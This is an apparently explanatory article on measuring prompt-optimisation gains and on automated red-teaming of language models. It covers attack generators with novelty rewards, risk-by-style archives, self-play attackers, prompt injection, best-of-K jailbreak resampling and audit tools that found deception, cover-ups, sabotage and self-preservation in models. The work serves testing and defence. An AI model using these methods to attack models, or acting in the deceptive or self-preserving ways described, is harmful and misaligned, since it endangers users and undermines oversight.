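The starting prompt and the winner should answer the same held-out examples. If the new prompt alone is right on b of n examples and the old prompt alone is right on c, the gain is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) used GEPA to optimize a prompt for Qwen3.8-27B, then compared it with the starting prompt on the same 250 problems from MATH-500. Only GEPA's prompt was right on 22 problems, and only the starting prompt was right on 3. The gain is 7.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 3.8 to 11.4. Treating the two scores as independent would widen the interval to 1.7 to 13.5.

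If two prompts disagree on a fifth of the company's 200 held-out tickets, the interval around the difference in their scores is about 6 points either way. Narrowing that to 3 points takes about 850 tickets. In Hu and Tang's loops, scoring the first and last prompts on 64 unused examples removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points, but that error was still as large as a typical gain.

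In other searches, gains often shrank on new examples. The 17 edited prompts in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) gained 7.9 points on validation examples and 5.2 on test examples. Of the 12 that improved on validation, nine also improved on the test and three got worse. In *SPLICE* (2026), one search on the sentiment dataset SST-5 raised accuracy from 54.0% to 59.9% on validation, but only from 56.2% to 56.3% on the test. Very small sets can hide real differences. Two prompts in *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) tied on 24 development examples but differed by 8.34 points on 120 held-out ones.

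A prompt's gain doesn't always shrink on the test. Across Zhou and Cheng's 45 searches, the average gain was 6.5 points on the examples used for selection and 4.5 on the test. On GPQA, a gain of 4.9 points became a loss of 1.7, and on IFBench, a gain of 10.7 became 2.9. But on both maths datasets, the gain was larger on the test. Two random samples can differ in difficulty, so the gap between the gains isn't due to overfitting alone.

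A simulation can estimate how large a gain luck alone would produce, before anyone uses the held-out set. Giummarra and colleagues took the difference between the winner's score and the starting prompt's on each development example, then subtracted the average difference. They flipped the signs of the results at random, once for each candidate the search had tried, and kept the highest average. They repeated this 20,000 times. For a maths run of SkillOpt, a method that edits a document of instructions placed before the task, the median simulated gain was 6.2 points. The observed gain was 6.0, and the held-out gain was only 0.4. For GEPA on the same benchmark, the observed gain of 6.0 was above the 95th percentile of simulated gains, 4.9, and accuracy also improved on held-out problems. The simulation treats candidates as unrelated, although the search builds each one from earlier ones, so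 it can give reason to doubt a gain but can't replace the held-out test.

### Repeated searches

An interval computed on held-out data describes one prompt, not what the same search would return if someone ran it again. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates the winning prompt's score from the expected performance, on new data, of whatever prompt a search with a given budget returns. A company shipping one prompt needs that prompt's score. To choose between search methods, a team needs the expected performance, which requires running several complete searches.

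Repeating a search can give very different results. On Banking77, four of Hu and Tang's eight searches with 16 examples produced prompts that scored lower than the starting prompt, even though the average score on the selection examples had risen by 12.5 points. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) reports a search method whose results varied so much with the random seed that accuracy sometimes fell to 13%. When Giummarra and colleagues repeated the whole GEPA search for Qwen on MATH-500, they got a different prompt. The gain was 4.8 points in one run and 7.6 in the other, but dozens of calls had failed in the earlier run, so server problems may explain part of the difference.

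The figure to report is the average held-out gain over all the searches, with its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the gain between searches divided by the square root of the number of searches. Adding held-out examples doesn't reduce the variation between searches.

Zhang and colleagues propose SIREN, a less compute-intensive procedure for use after a search. It freezes a shortlist of prompts and repeatedly splits a separate pool of examples in two, using one half to set a weight for each prompt and the other to measure the weighted result. In the main experiments, a prompt that scores 80% gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 70%, so the estimate is closer to the shortlist's average than to the winner's accuracy. SIREN's intervals also treat the completed search as fixed, so they don't account for how another search might have turned out.

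### A simple method with the same budget

A complicated search may beat a simple one just because it tries more prompts. To check, one can give both the same number of model calls, including those used on rejected candidates.

*Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) built such a comparison from APE's basic method. Its search proposes prompts from random examples and keeps the best, without revising any. With GPT-4.1 Mini, it averaged 61.1% over the six tasks Agrawal and colleagues used, matching GEPA. It needed an average of 1,761 rollouts per task, compared with 3,936 for GEPA, and cost $7.70 instead of $11.34.

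The averages don't show how results differed between tasks. GEPA was 6 points ahead on HotpotQA and also ahead on LiveBench-Math, while the simple search did better on IFBench, PUPA and HoVer. The simple search had done poorly on HoVer with a small budget, so Chen reported a longer run with about as many rollouts as GEPA's. The GPT-4.1 Mini average also comes from a single seed. The result is good evidence that proposing and selecting account for much of GEPA's gain on some tasks, but reading traces may still help on tasks that take more reasoning.

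Chen's other comparison changes only whether the generator is trained. StablePrompt trains it with reinforcement learning, and Chen ran StablePrompt with the generator's weights frozen. On six classification datasets, the frozen version scored 77.1% and the trained one 76.7%. Training raised scores by 2.3 points on more open-ended tasks and by 1.8 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. On a set of tasks that require working out an instruction from examples, the trained version scored 48.7% and the frozen one 44.3% after 30 passes through the data, but the frozen one reached 48.6% after 100. Both versions used Gemma 1.1 7B, a small and now old model.

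*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) separates the effect of more attempts from the effect of checking them. On Web of Lies, a logic task, generating five rewrites and keeping the one that did best on validation examples beat accepting each rewrite unchecked (p = 0.0014). Generating and checking only one rewrite gave no significant benefit (p = 0.44), so most of the gain in that experiment seems to have come from the extra attempts. Many of the paper's other experiments showed no gain from checking.

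### A plain hand-written prompt

A search that starts from a poor prompt can produce a large gain that a person could have achieved in ten minutes. Giummarra and colleagues compared four prompts on two models: a single line, the best GEPA prompt, the single line plus SkillOpt's document, and a prompt that a person wrote using ordinary good practice. The scores are percentages on 500 held-out HotpotQA questions and 250 maths problems. The HotpotQA score gives partial credit for overlapping words.

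| | HotpotQA, DeepSeek V4 Flash | HotpotQA, Qwen3.8-27B | MATH-500, DeepSeek V4 Flash | MATH-500, Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 81.5 | 82.2 | 85.2 | 82.8 |
| GEPA | 80.9 | 82.2 | 90.8 | 90.4 |
| SkillOpt | 75.3 | 78.9 | 85.6 | 86.4 |
| Hand-written | 79.4 | 79.7 | 87.2 | 86.8 |

No other prompt beat the single-line prompt on HotpotQA. GEPA returned it unchanged for Qwen, while SkillOpt's prompt for the same model gained 15.6 points on the examples used for selection and lost 3.2 on the held-out ones. In the DeepSeek run, SkillOpt accepted an edit that told the model to include qualifiers in its answers, which changed "8,211" to "8,211 at the 2010 census". On MATH-500, GEPA beat the hand-written prompt by 3.6 points on each model. This is a fairer measure of what the search added than the gains of 5.6 and 7.6 points over the single-line prompt.

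It also helps to read the answers that change between prompts. On DeepSeek, 18 maths problems were marked correct only with GEPA's prompt. With the single-line prompt, the model reached its output limit before giving a final answer on 12 of them, and gave the right value in a form the scorer rejected on the other 6. The audit found no case in which the new prompt corrected faulty mathematical reasoning.

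Prompt search adds little when the starting prompt is already good. In a pilot by Giummarra and colleagues, GEPA ran for ten hours from a hand-tuned HotpotQA prompt and returned it unchanged, and SkillOpt rejected all 20 edits it tried. Hu and Tang restarted their loop from a competent instruction. With 16 selection examples, the loop's reported gains were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. With 256 examples, the held-out gains were 4.3 and 1.8 points. *Compile as Hypothesis* also found no statistically significant accuracy gain from structured prompt search on frontier reasoning models. These results don't rule out gains for a strong model on an unfamiliar task, where the prompt can supply rules or formats that the model can't get any other way.

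### Transfer to another model or a later version

Some optimised prompts work well on models they were not written for. GEPA's prompts for Qwen3 8B also improved results on GPT-4.1 Mini, and Gao and colleagues found that a prompt trained on Qwen3-4B did the same on the larger Qwen3-30B. GRACE, the method in *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), produced prompts for DeepSeek-V3 that usually also beat the starting prompts on Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. The gains on these two models were generally smaller than on DeepSeek-V3, and in a few cases the optimised prompt did worse than the original.

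Broader comparisons are less encouraging. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested prompts optimised for each of 11 models on the other ten, using 400 questions about whether one text follows from another. Accuracy fell by 1.4% on average. *APO-DD* (2026) used prompt search to untangle interleaved conversations. Some prompts that had consistently improved results on Qwen3.5-9B did worse than the starting prompt on Gemma-4-12B.

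A large gain on one model is also a poor guide to whether a prompt will help other models. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested transfer on 559 puzzles. The prompt chosen for a model called Jev 1.13 improved all seven other models. The prompt chosen for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite had the largest gain on its own model but made five of the other seven worse. Each prompt was chosen by its best single run on the test puzzles, so the gains on the original models are probably inflated and some of the apparent loss in transfer is selection bias.

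How well a prompt transfers between models is only an indirect guide to how it will perform after a provider updates one of them. The safe practice is to treat an update as a new model and test both the optimised prompt and the starting prompt on it. If the optimised prompt no longer performs better, there is reason to return to the starting prompt, which is usually shorter and cheaper.

### When a language model does the scoring

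Testing on held-out tasks corrects for luck, but not for a bias in the judge that scores them, such as a preference for long answers. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), GEPA raised the agent's score from 0.672 to 0.874 on 24 validation tasks, but only from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 held-out tasks, so about three-fifths of the apparent gain disappeared. The paper attributes the gap to selection on a small sample with a noisy judge. Because the held-out test used the same scoring as the search, it can't show whether the remaining gain of 0.079 came from better research or from reports that suited the judge.

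There is little direct evidence on how often optimised prompts raise a judge's scores without improving the work. Hu and Tang, Giummarra and colleagues, and Zhou and Cheng all scored answers with fixed rules. The closest parallel in their results is GEPA's maths prompt, which came to include the answer key's formatting conventions, but these were visible and mostly harmless. A language-model judge's preferences are harder to list, so a reviewer should have people compare a sample of old and new outputs without knowing which prompt produced them. Comparing outputs of similar length helps to show whether the judge was rewarding length.

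### Behaviour outside the metric

Even a correct judge measures only what its instructions cover. On the 500 research tasks above, the new prompt improved 287 results and worsened 147, which the average doesn't show. GEPA's maths prompt for Qwen cut the average response time by 31% but was so much longer that each answer used 63% more tokens in total.

There is even less evidence about refusals and honesty, and the three studies with fixed scoring rules measured neither. Prompt optimisation could plausibly do harm here. MATH-500 gives no credit for a missing answer and no penalty for a wrong one, so guessing can't lower the score. The prompts that GEPA and SkillOpt found for Qwen both required a final answer. That is sensible on a maths test, but a similar instruction in a medical or legal assistant could discourage the model from admitting that it doesn't know.

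Testing for this requires a second fixed set of requests, kept out of the search. For a support assistant, the set could include questions that can't be answered from its documents, requests it should refuse, and harmless requests that resemble them, such as a customer asking how to delete their own account. Running the old and new prompts on this set shows whether the model now invents answers, refuses more, or refuses less. The set needs its own pass mark, agreed before the search, because a gain in the main score can make it tempting to excuse a new failure.

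## How to generate adversarial test cases with a language model

A red-teaming search needs to find many different test cases, unlike a prompt search, which can stop at one good prompt, because a developer who sees the same failure a thousand times learns about only one weakness. Its results therefore need two measures: yield, the share of test cases that make the target misbehave, and coverage, the share of the relevant kinds of misbehaviour for which the search has found at least one example. Yield is fairly easy to raise, and much of the research since 2022 has tried to raise it without losing variety.

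### Steps of a red-teaming search

1. State the unwanted behaviour so precisely that two people reading the same reply would agree on whether it occurred. For the travel company's chatbot, "reveals another customer's booking" works better than "breaches privacy".
2. Choose a generator and decide what it may control. If the target reads web pages, the generator might be allowed to change one page but not the target's own instructions.
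3. Send each test case to the target and save the whole reply.
4. Have a judge score the reply.
5. Feed the results back to the generator, as examples in its prompt, as a reward in training, or through an archive of the best test cases so far.
6. Remove near-duplicates and count the remaining failures by category.
7. Have people read a sample, including some replies that the judge passed.

A generator with ordinary safety training may refuse to write adversarial test cases, so Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, started from a model without that training. Safety training isn't always an obstacle, though. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, turned a safety-trained model into an effective attacker.

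It also helps to record how many attempts each failure took. In *AdversaBench*, Khandelwal (2026) ran a loop from 45 starting prompts against a deliberately weak model, and all 45 ended in a failure that a panel of judges confirmed. The failure rate was therefore 100% for every kind of task, but tasks with exact instructions took 2.4 attempts on average to break, compared with 1.1 for reasoning and tool use.

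### Four ways to write the questions

In 2022, Perez and colleagues compared four versions of the generator. For the simplest, which needed no additional training, they gave Gopher a one-line instruction to list questions and sampled half a million different ones. The classifier labelled 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7%) as offensive.

The second version added five earlier questions to the instruction, as in the travel example. It drew each question with probability proportional to e^(r/T), where r is the classifier's probability that the reply to that question was offensive and T was 0.1. The tourist question would be about 7,300 times as likely to be drawn as the breakfast question. This version raised the yield and kept the questions about as varied as before.

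For the third version, Perez and colleagues trained the generator on questions that had already caused failures. The yield was similar to that of the second version, but the questions were less varied.

The fourth version used reinforcement learning, starting from the trained generator. The training loss had a term weighted α that penalised the generator for moving away from its starting point, and a term weighted 1 − α that rewarded offensive replies. With α at 0.3, the generator collapsed onto the "invisible" questions described in the first section. With α at 0.4, the questions were less effective at drawing offensive replies but more varied.

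A tester can use the same loop to look for other failures by changing the generator's instruction or the scoring. Perez and colleagues found replies that gave out real phone numbers as the chatbot's own, and replies that repeated private training data. They also generated whole conversations, in which one offensive reply made later ones more likely.

### Rewards for novelty

Reinforcement learning collapses in this way because a repeated success earns as much as a new one. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, changed the reward so that repetition pays less. Their generator maximises the average of

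R(y) − β·KL − λ·log π(x) + Σ λᵢBᵢ(x),

where x is the test case and y is the target's reply. R(y) measures how bad the reply is. The KL term is the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which keeps the text readable. The third term rewards test cases that the generator was unlikely to write, and so encourages randomness. Each Bᵢ measures how different x is from all the test cases generated so far. One version counts shared sequences of words, and the other compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

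The last term, the novelty reward, falls each time the generator repeats earlier questions. Without it, a random generator can keep returning to the same few questions. Hong and colleagues found that sampling more randomly, even at a much higher temperature, produced less variety than their method did, and that the randomness term alone didn't reduce the overlap in wording between test cases.

When the target model's task was to continue film reviews, the novelty rewards produced more varied test cases with about the same yield. On instruction-following models, they increased both variety and yield, probably because effective test cases were harder to find there and the extra exploration helped.

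Hong and colleagues also tried the method on Llama 2 7B Chat, which had produced no toxic replies in a published test. A generator with only 137 million parameters found 196 prompts whose replies a classifier labeled toxic. The four examples in the body of the paper are less alarming than that label suggests. In the one with the highest score, 94%, the target politely told the user that becoming a doctor wasn't feasible for a language model. Few people would call that confused reply toxic, so the number of real failures could be much lower than 196.

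### An archive of risks and styles

A novelty reward pushes the generator away from what it has already written, but not towards any particular kind of prompt. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) guides the search with an archive, a grid with ten categories of risk, such as fraud or self-harm, along one side and ten styles of attack along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt.

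In each round, the search samples a stored prompt and picks a different cell, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak. The generator rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's risk and style. If the result is too similar to the original, the search discards it. Otherwise the target answers, and a judge compares its reply with the reply to the prompt already in that cell. The cell keeps the prompt that led to the more unsafe reply.

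Samvelyan and colleagues had a judge compare replies instead of scoring them on a fixed scale, because scores eventually reach the maximum and then can't show further improvement in the prompts. The judge votes several times with the replies in different orders, since judges can favour whichever reply comes first.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the archived prompts drew unsafe replies from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, according to GPT-4. The figure was 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These percentages cover only the prompts the search kept, so they can't be compared with Perez and colleagues' 3.7%, which covers everything the generator wrote.

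The search worked better when it could move prompts between cells than when it could only improve each prompt within its own cell. It also did worse when it wrote each prompt from scratch. A prompt that works for one risk often needs only a small change to work for a related one.

Here is a small archive for the travel chatbot, with invented numbers. The rows are risks and the columns are ways the test reaches the chatbot. Each cell gives the number of different test cases that had succeeded after the first week and after the second.

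| | One message | Several messages | Attached document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults a customer | 5 → 41 | 3 → 14 | 0 → 0 |
| Reveals another customer's booking | 0 → 0 | 2 → 3 | 0 → 0 |
| Invents refund terms | 2 → 2 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

The search found failures in four of the nine cells in the first week and in no new cells in the second, so coverage stayed at 44%. The total number of successes rose from 12 to 60, which on its own would look like excellent progress.

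The successes have also become more concentrated. The effective number of cells is 1/Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of successes in cell i, and it equals the actual number when the successes are evenly spread. It falls from 3.4 to 1.9 because 41 of the 60 successes are now in one cell.

An archive that keeps one prompt per cell would hold four prompts after either week. The search would probably target an empty cell next, for example by taking a multi-message prompt that revealed a booking and rewriting it as an attached document. One success there would raise the total only from 60 to 61, but coverage from 44% to 56%. The company should also record the number of attempts in each cell, since an empty cell is weak evidence that such attacks fail if the search has tried it only three times.

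The grid covers only the kinds of failure that someone listed, and *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that coarse categories can miss rare cases. Keeping only one prompt per cell also discards different failures that fall in the same cell. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps every prompt that passes a quality threshold. This preserves more of those failures but makes the archive's size a poor guide to its coverage.

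### Choosing goals before searching for attacks

Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI split the work into two steps. First, a language model writes many goals, each with a yes-or-no question for judging whether a reply meets it. This step is easy because the goals only have to be varied. Then reinforcement learning trains a generator to find attacks that achieve the goals.

In the full version, the generator makes several attempts at each goal and receives the results of the earlier ones. From the second attempt on, it gets a higher reward for attacks that differ from the previous ones. Attacks on the same goal share a topic, so the method removes the part of each attack's embedding that relates to the goals and compares the rest, which is mostly style.

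The method multiplies the rewards for success, novelty and brevity. Leaving length aside, an attack that scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for novelty gets 0.09, while one that scores 0.6 on both gets 0.36. If the method added the rewards instead, the generator could do well on success alone.

Beutel and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 Turbo, using a moderation classifier to decide whether a reply was unsafe. Results for the trained methods are averages of three runs, and higher diversity scores mean more varied attacks.

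| Method | Success rate | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted generator, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Hong and colleagues' novelty rewards | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals, one attempt at a time | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Separate goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, with novelty measured on style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

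Using separate goals produced much more varied test cases than plain reinforcement learning, with a modestly lower success rate. The comparison with novelty rewards is less certain because that method's success rate varied by 42 percentage points either way between runs.

A larger problem with the success column is that the classifier counts any unsafe reply, whether or not it achieves the generator's goal. When attacks were judged by the goals' own questions, only 15% succeeded in the single-attempt version and 3% in the versions with several attempts. The generator had mostly learned to elicit replies that the classifier counts, regardless of the goal. So a long and varied list of goals is no evidence of coverage unless the evaluator checks whether the attacks achieve each one.

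This didn't happen with prompt injection, where text placed in material the target reads, such as a web page, is meant to divert the target from the user's request. The goal's own question was the only measure of success in that case. The trained generators succeeded 32% to 42% of the time, compared with 2% without training.

### Training attack and defence together

All these searches attack a fixed target. If the developer then trains the target to resist the attacks, the search has to start again. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, a method that trains one model both to attack and to resist attacks.

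The model first plays the attacker and rewrites a starting request. It then plays the defender and answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning. If a classifier labels the answer harmful, the attacker receives a reward and the defender receives an equal penalty.

A defender could win that game by refusing every request. To prevent this, some of the starting requests are harmless, and the attacker also wins if the defender refuses one of them. The attacker gets a further reward if a harmless request is still harmless after the rewrite, which discourages it from provoking refusals by making the request harmful.

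Liu and colleagues prove that the defender would be safe if this contest reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. Suppose safe replies score zero or more, harmful replies score below zero, and a refusal scores zero. The defender can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium can't be below zero. If some prompt still drew a harmful reply, the attacker could gain by switching to that prompt and pushing the average below zero, so the contest wouldn't have been at equilibrium.

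The proof is sound, but it covers only safety as judged by the reward model, so any error in that model carries over to the result. Real training is also unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

The experiments are better evidence. An attacker trained against a fixed defender settled into a few patterns, while self-play produced attacks that were 17.8% more varied across five Llama and Qwen models. On models that already had safety training, self-play cut attack success by 95% in the best case on a set of 14 safety benchmarks. Self-play alone could make the models worse at open conversation, so Liu and colleagues added ordinary training examples to limit the damage.

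### Red-teaming models for new goals

A generator trained to provoke insults is of little use for testing whether a coding assistant will write malware. Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a generator, Qwen3-8B, to take any goal described in plain language. A larger model expanded each goal into specific cases and wrote a list of questions for judging success, and a judge used those questions to reward the generator. The goals came from garak, an open-source program for finding weaknesses in language models.

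The average success rate rose from 34% to 85% on the goals used in training, and from 21% to 29% on new goals. A language model judged the attempts at the training goals, while garak's own programs scored the attempts at the new ones, so part of the gap could come from the scoring. Another version of the model reached 38% on the new goals, but it did not do best in validation, and picking it after seeing that result would repeat the selection error described in the previous section.

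For some of the new goals, no attack succeeded, because the instructions given to the generator had drifted from what garak was checking for. In one case, the instructions didn't fully specify the kind of output that garak would count. These zero success rates don't measure how well the target resists attacks.

After training, successful attacks were also slightly less diverse on average. Adding a diversity reward helped in one set-up and made training collapse in another. All the results come from single runs, so it is hard to know how much they would change if repeated.

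OpenAI has built a red-teaming model on a far larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker trained by self-play against many different defenders at once, which makes it harder to succeed by exploiting one defender's quirks. The attacker can test a draft on the defender, see the result and revise the draft before submitting a final version. In an experiment with an untrained attacker, revising drafts succeeded in more cases than making the same number of independent attempts.

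The attacker may change only what an outsider could plausibly change, either one tool response or a few unprivileged files. Programs and language models check whether each attack follows these rules, and an invalid attack gets no reward. Without these checks, the attacker could learn to succeed by editing parts of the test that no real attacker could reach.

Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red finds working attacks on all of OpenAI's GPT-5 models up to GPT-5.5, and that OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6. They say GPT-5.6 resists attacks well across a broad set of tests, but that robustness "remains far from solved". These are OpenAI's results on its own models, and GPT-Red is not an independent test of GPT-5.6 because it helped train that model.

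### Agents that run a whole audit

Some failures appear only after a long exchange, or when a model has tools and a task to finish. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates tests for these failures. A researcher writes a short description of a scenario. According to Anthropic, the auditor, which is the generator in this loop, can then write the target's system message, speak as the user, invent tools and make up their results. A judge reads the transcript and scores it on several scales.

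For example, a researcher might ask whether a bookkeeping assistant hides its own mistakes. The auditor sets up an imaginary company with a ledger tool, lets the target make entries, and then returns a tool result showing that one entry was wrong. The target can report the error or cover it up. If the conversation is unproductive, the auditor can roll it back to an earlier point and try something else, so it searches a tree of possible conversations.

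Petri's first tests, on 14 models, found deception and inappropriate whistleblowing, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute used an early version to test Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), released in January, added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make the tests more realistic, because a target may behave differently if it recognises a test. Version 3.0, released in May, lets researchers adjust the auditor and the target separately. At the same time, Anthropic transferred the project to Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

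Realism is still a weak point. Anthropic asked a judge to choose the more realistic of two transcripts, one from a Petri coding audit and one from real use of Claude Code. The judge chose the audit only 4.6% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. When the auditor had real system prompts, tool definitions and code, the figure rose to 32.8%. These materials helped less in scenarios with very high stakes or an implausible task, because the task itself was the main problem.

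Petri searches broadly and can turn up behaviour nobody was looking for. Bloom, a companion tool, measures one behaviour the researcher has already chosen. It generates many scenarios and reports how often the behaviour occurs and how severe it is (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025, *Bloom*). The first release, in December 2025, covered 16 models and four behaviours. Storyboard18's *Anthropic launches Bloom to study real-world AI behaviour* lists these as delusional sycophancy, sabotage over a long task when instructed to, self-preservation and bias in the model's own favour.

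Gupta and colleagues found that Bloom's scores correlated strongly with their own labels, and that Bloom reliably separated ordinary models from ones they had deliberately made misaligned. This is good evidence that Bloom can rank models on a behaviour. But the rates it measures apply to the scenarios it writes, so a model that misbehaves in 10% of them won't necessarily misbehave in 10% of real conversations, where the conditions that provoke the behaviour may be much rarer.

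### Automated and human testers

Few studies compare generators directly with people, and the best evidence is on yield. In 2022, Perez and colleagues compared their generators with 2,598 questions written by paid human testers. The generator trained with α at 0.4 matched the human questions in both difficulty and variety. By 2026, a model had outperformed human testers, at least for prompt injection. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than the testers did, on scenarios from a public competition that were not part of its training. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the testers on the same scenarios when it wrote a single attack. GPT-Red also improves with more computing time, so the size of its lead depends on how much it is given.

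Two sets of test questions can score similarly for variety but contain different kinds of questions. In Perez and colleagues' comparison, 36% of the questions written by people were offensive, compared with at most 19% for the generators trained by reinforcement learning and 2.3% for the untrained one. People more often provoked the chatbot, while the generators found more of the ordinary questions that also led to bad replies. A company that used only people or only generators would probably miss failures that the other would find.

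Diversity scores can also mislead. Beutel and colleagues noticed that attacks from the novelty-reward method looked fairly uniform to a human reader even though their measured diversity seemed high. Reading a sample from each category is a quick way to catch this.

Severity is the hardest to compare. The classifier in the 2022 study estimated how likely a reply was to be offensive, not how much harm it would do. Padmakumar and colleagues found cases where the target refused the exact request but supplied related code, and they say that only a security expert could judge how dangerous that code was. They also leave open whether human testers would explore more of a model's behaviour with help from a trained generator. That comparison may be more useful to a company deciding how to divide the work.

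## How to score and compare attack success

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on how successes are counted as well as on the attacks. Beutel and colleagues, for example, got different success rates when they judged the same attacks in two ways. To compare two ASRs, a reader needs to know what each one counts and how often its judge is wrong.

### What the rate estimates

A clinical trial reports how many of its own patients survived, but doctors use that figure to predict how other patients will do. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an ASR in the same way, as an estimate of something beyond the test. What it estimates depends on the criterion for success, the distribution of goals, and the rule for combining several attempts at a goal into one result. The travel company could test its chatbot in two ways:

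| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | The reply promises refund terms that the company doesn't offer | The reply discusses refunds without refusing |
| Goals | Refund requests from customer records | Refund tricks that a model invented |
| Attempts | One reply per goal | Any success in 50 replies per goal |

Test B would probably give a much higher rate for the same chatbot. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore set two conditions for a fair comparison. The two rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and each must estimate its quantity accurately. Running more tests can't fix a comparison that fails the first condition, just as enrolling more patients wouldn't justify comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

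Some prompts used to test attacks don't ask for anything harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large study of jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They found that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities. Seven others were borderline and two were harmless. The jailbreak study had reported a success rate above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in that category. Success rates for different categories are also hard to compare, because nobody has matched the difficulty of the prompts. A model may look weaker on fraud than on hate speech only because it was easier to get answers to the fraud prompts.

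Whether the attacker could practise on the target also matters. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with single-message jailbreaks. They had used one of these models, Qwen 2.5 7B, to generate prompts for one attack and to help choose the settings for others. They noticed the overlap only after the test, and they warn that Qwen may look more vulnerable than it is.

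### One attempt or many

If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p at 1%, that is about 10% for 10 attempts, 39% for 50 and 98% for 392.

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two attacks, Generation Exploitation and GCG. Generation Exploitation varies the settings that control how a model samples its words. It tried 49 settings with eight replies each, 392 in total, then used a scoring model to pick the most promising reply and counted a success if the judge accepted it. GCG spent 500 steps searching for a string of characters to add to the request, then took a single reply. The reported success rates on Llama 2 13B Chat were 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. The first is close to a best-of-392 rate and the second is a one-shot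 rate, so comparing them doesn't show which method is better. A fairer test would also have given GCG 392 attempts, using strings from different steps of its search.

Chouldechova and colleagues then collected 49 replies per prompt at every setting. The one-shot rate on the 13B model stayed around 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the replies are). The share of prompts with at least one success rose steadily as the replies became more random.

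A best-of-K rate can climb while the one-shot rate stays level, because the one-shot rate is an average that doesn't show how success is spread over the goals. Suppose attacks on one model always succeed for 20 of 100 goals and never for the other 80, while attacks on another model have a 20% chance of success for every goal. Both models have a one-shot rate of 20%, but after 49 attempts per goal, the first is still at 20% and the second is at almost 100%. Making the settings more random moved Llama 2 towards the second pattern. Many prompts succeeded less often, but more of the prompts that had almost never worked gained a small chance of success.

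It is unclear how much a sophisticated jailbreak adds to simply repeating the request. The study behind the 160 prompts gave each of 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries per prompt, but its baseline was a single unmodified request. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline success rate was 31% and the best method's was 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unmodified prompt 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, at least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the prompts.

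They caution against comparing the 83% directly with the 88%, because they used a different judge. They expect the two judges to agree on most replies but didn't test this. Both figures may also be too high, because a judge has more chances to make a mistake when it scores fifty replies. The rerun is still good evidence that much of the gap between 31% and 88% could come from the number of attempts. A new attack should have to beat resampling with the same K, judge and prompts.

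Which success rate to report depends on the threat. An attacker typing prompts can retry many times, so the relevant figure is best-of-K, with K set to the number of attempts such a person could make. An instruction hidden in a web page that an assistant reads once gets one attempt, so the single-attempt rate applies. Reporting the rate at several values of K, including K = 1, covers both cases and shows how quickly success rises with more attempts.

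### How a judge's errors change the rate

Let α be the true success rate for single attempts, the share of replies that really meet the criterion. The judge flags a share TPR of those replies, and it wrongly flags a share FPR of the remaining 1 − α. The expected measured rate is therefore

E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

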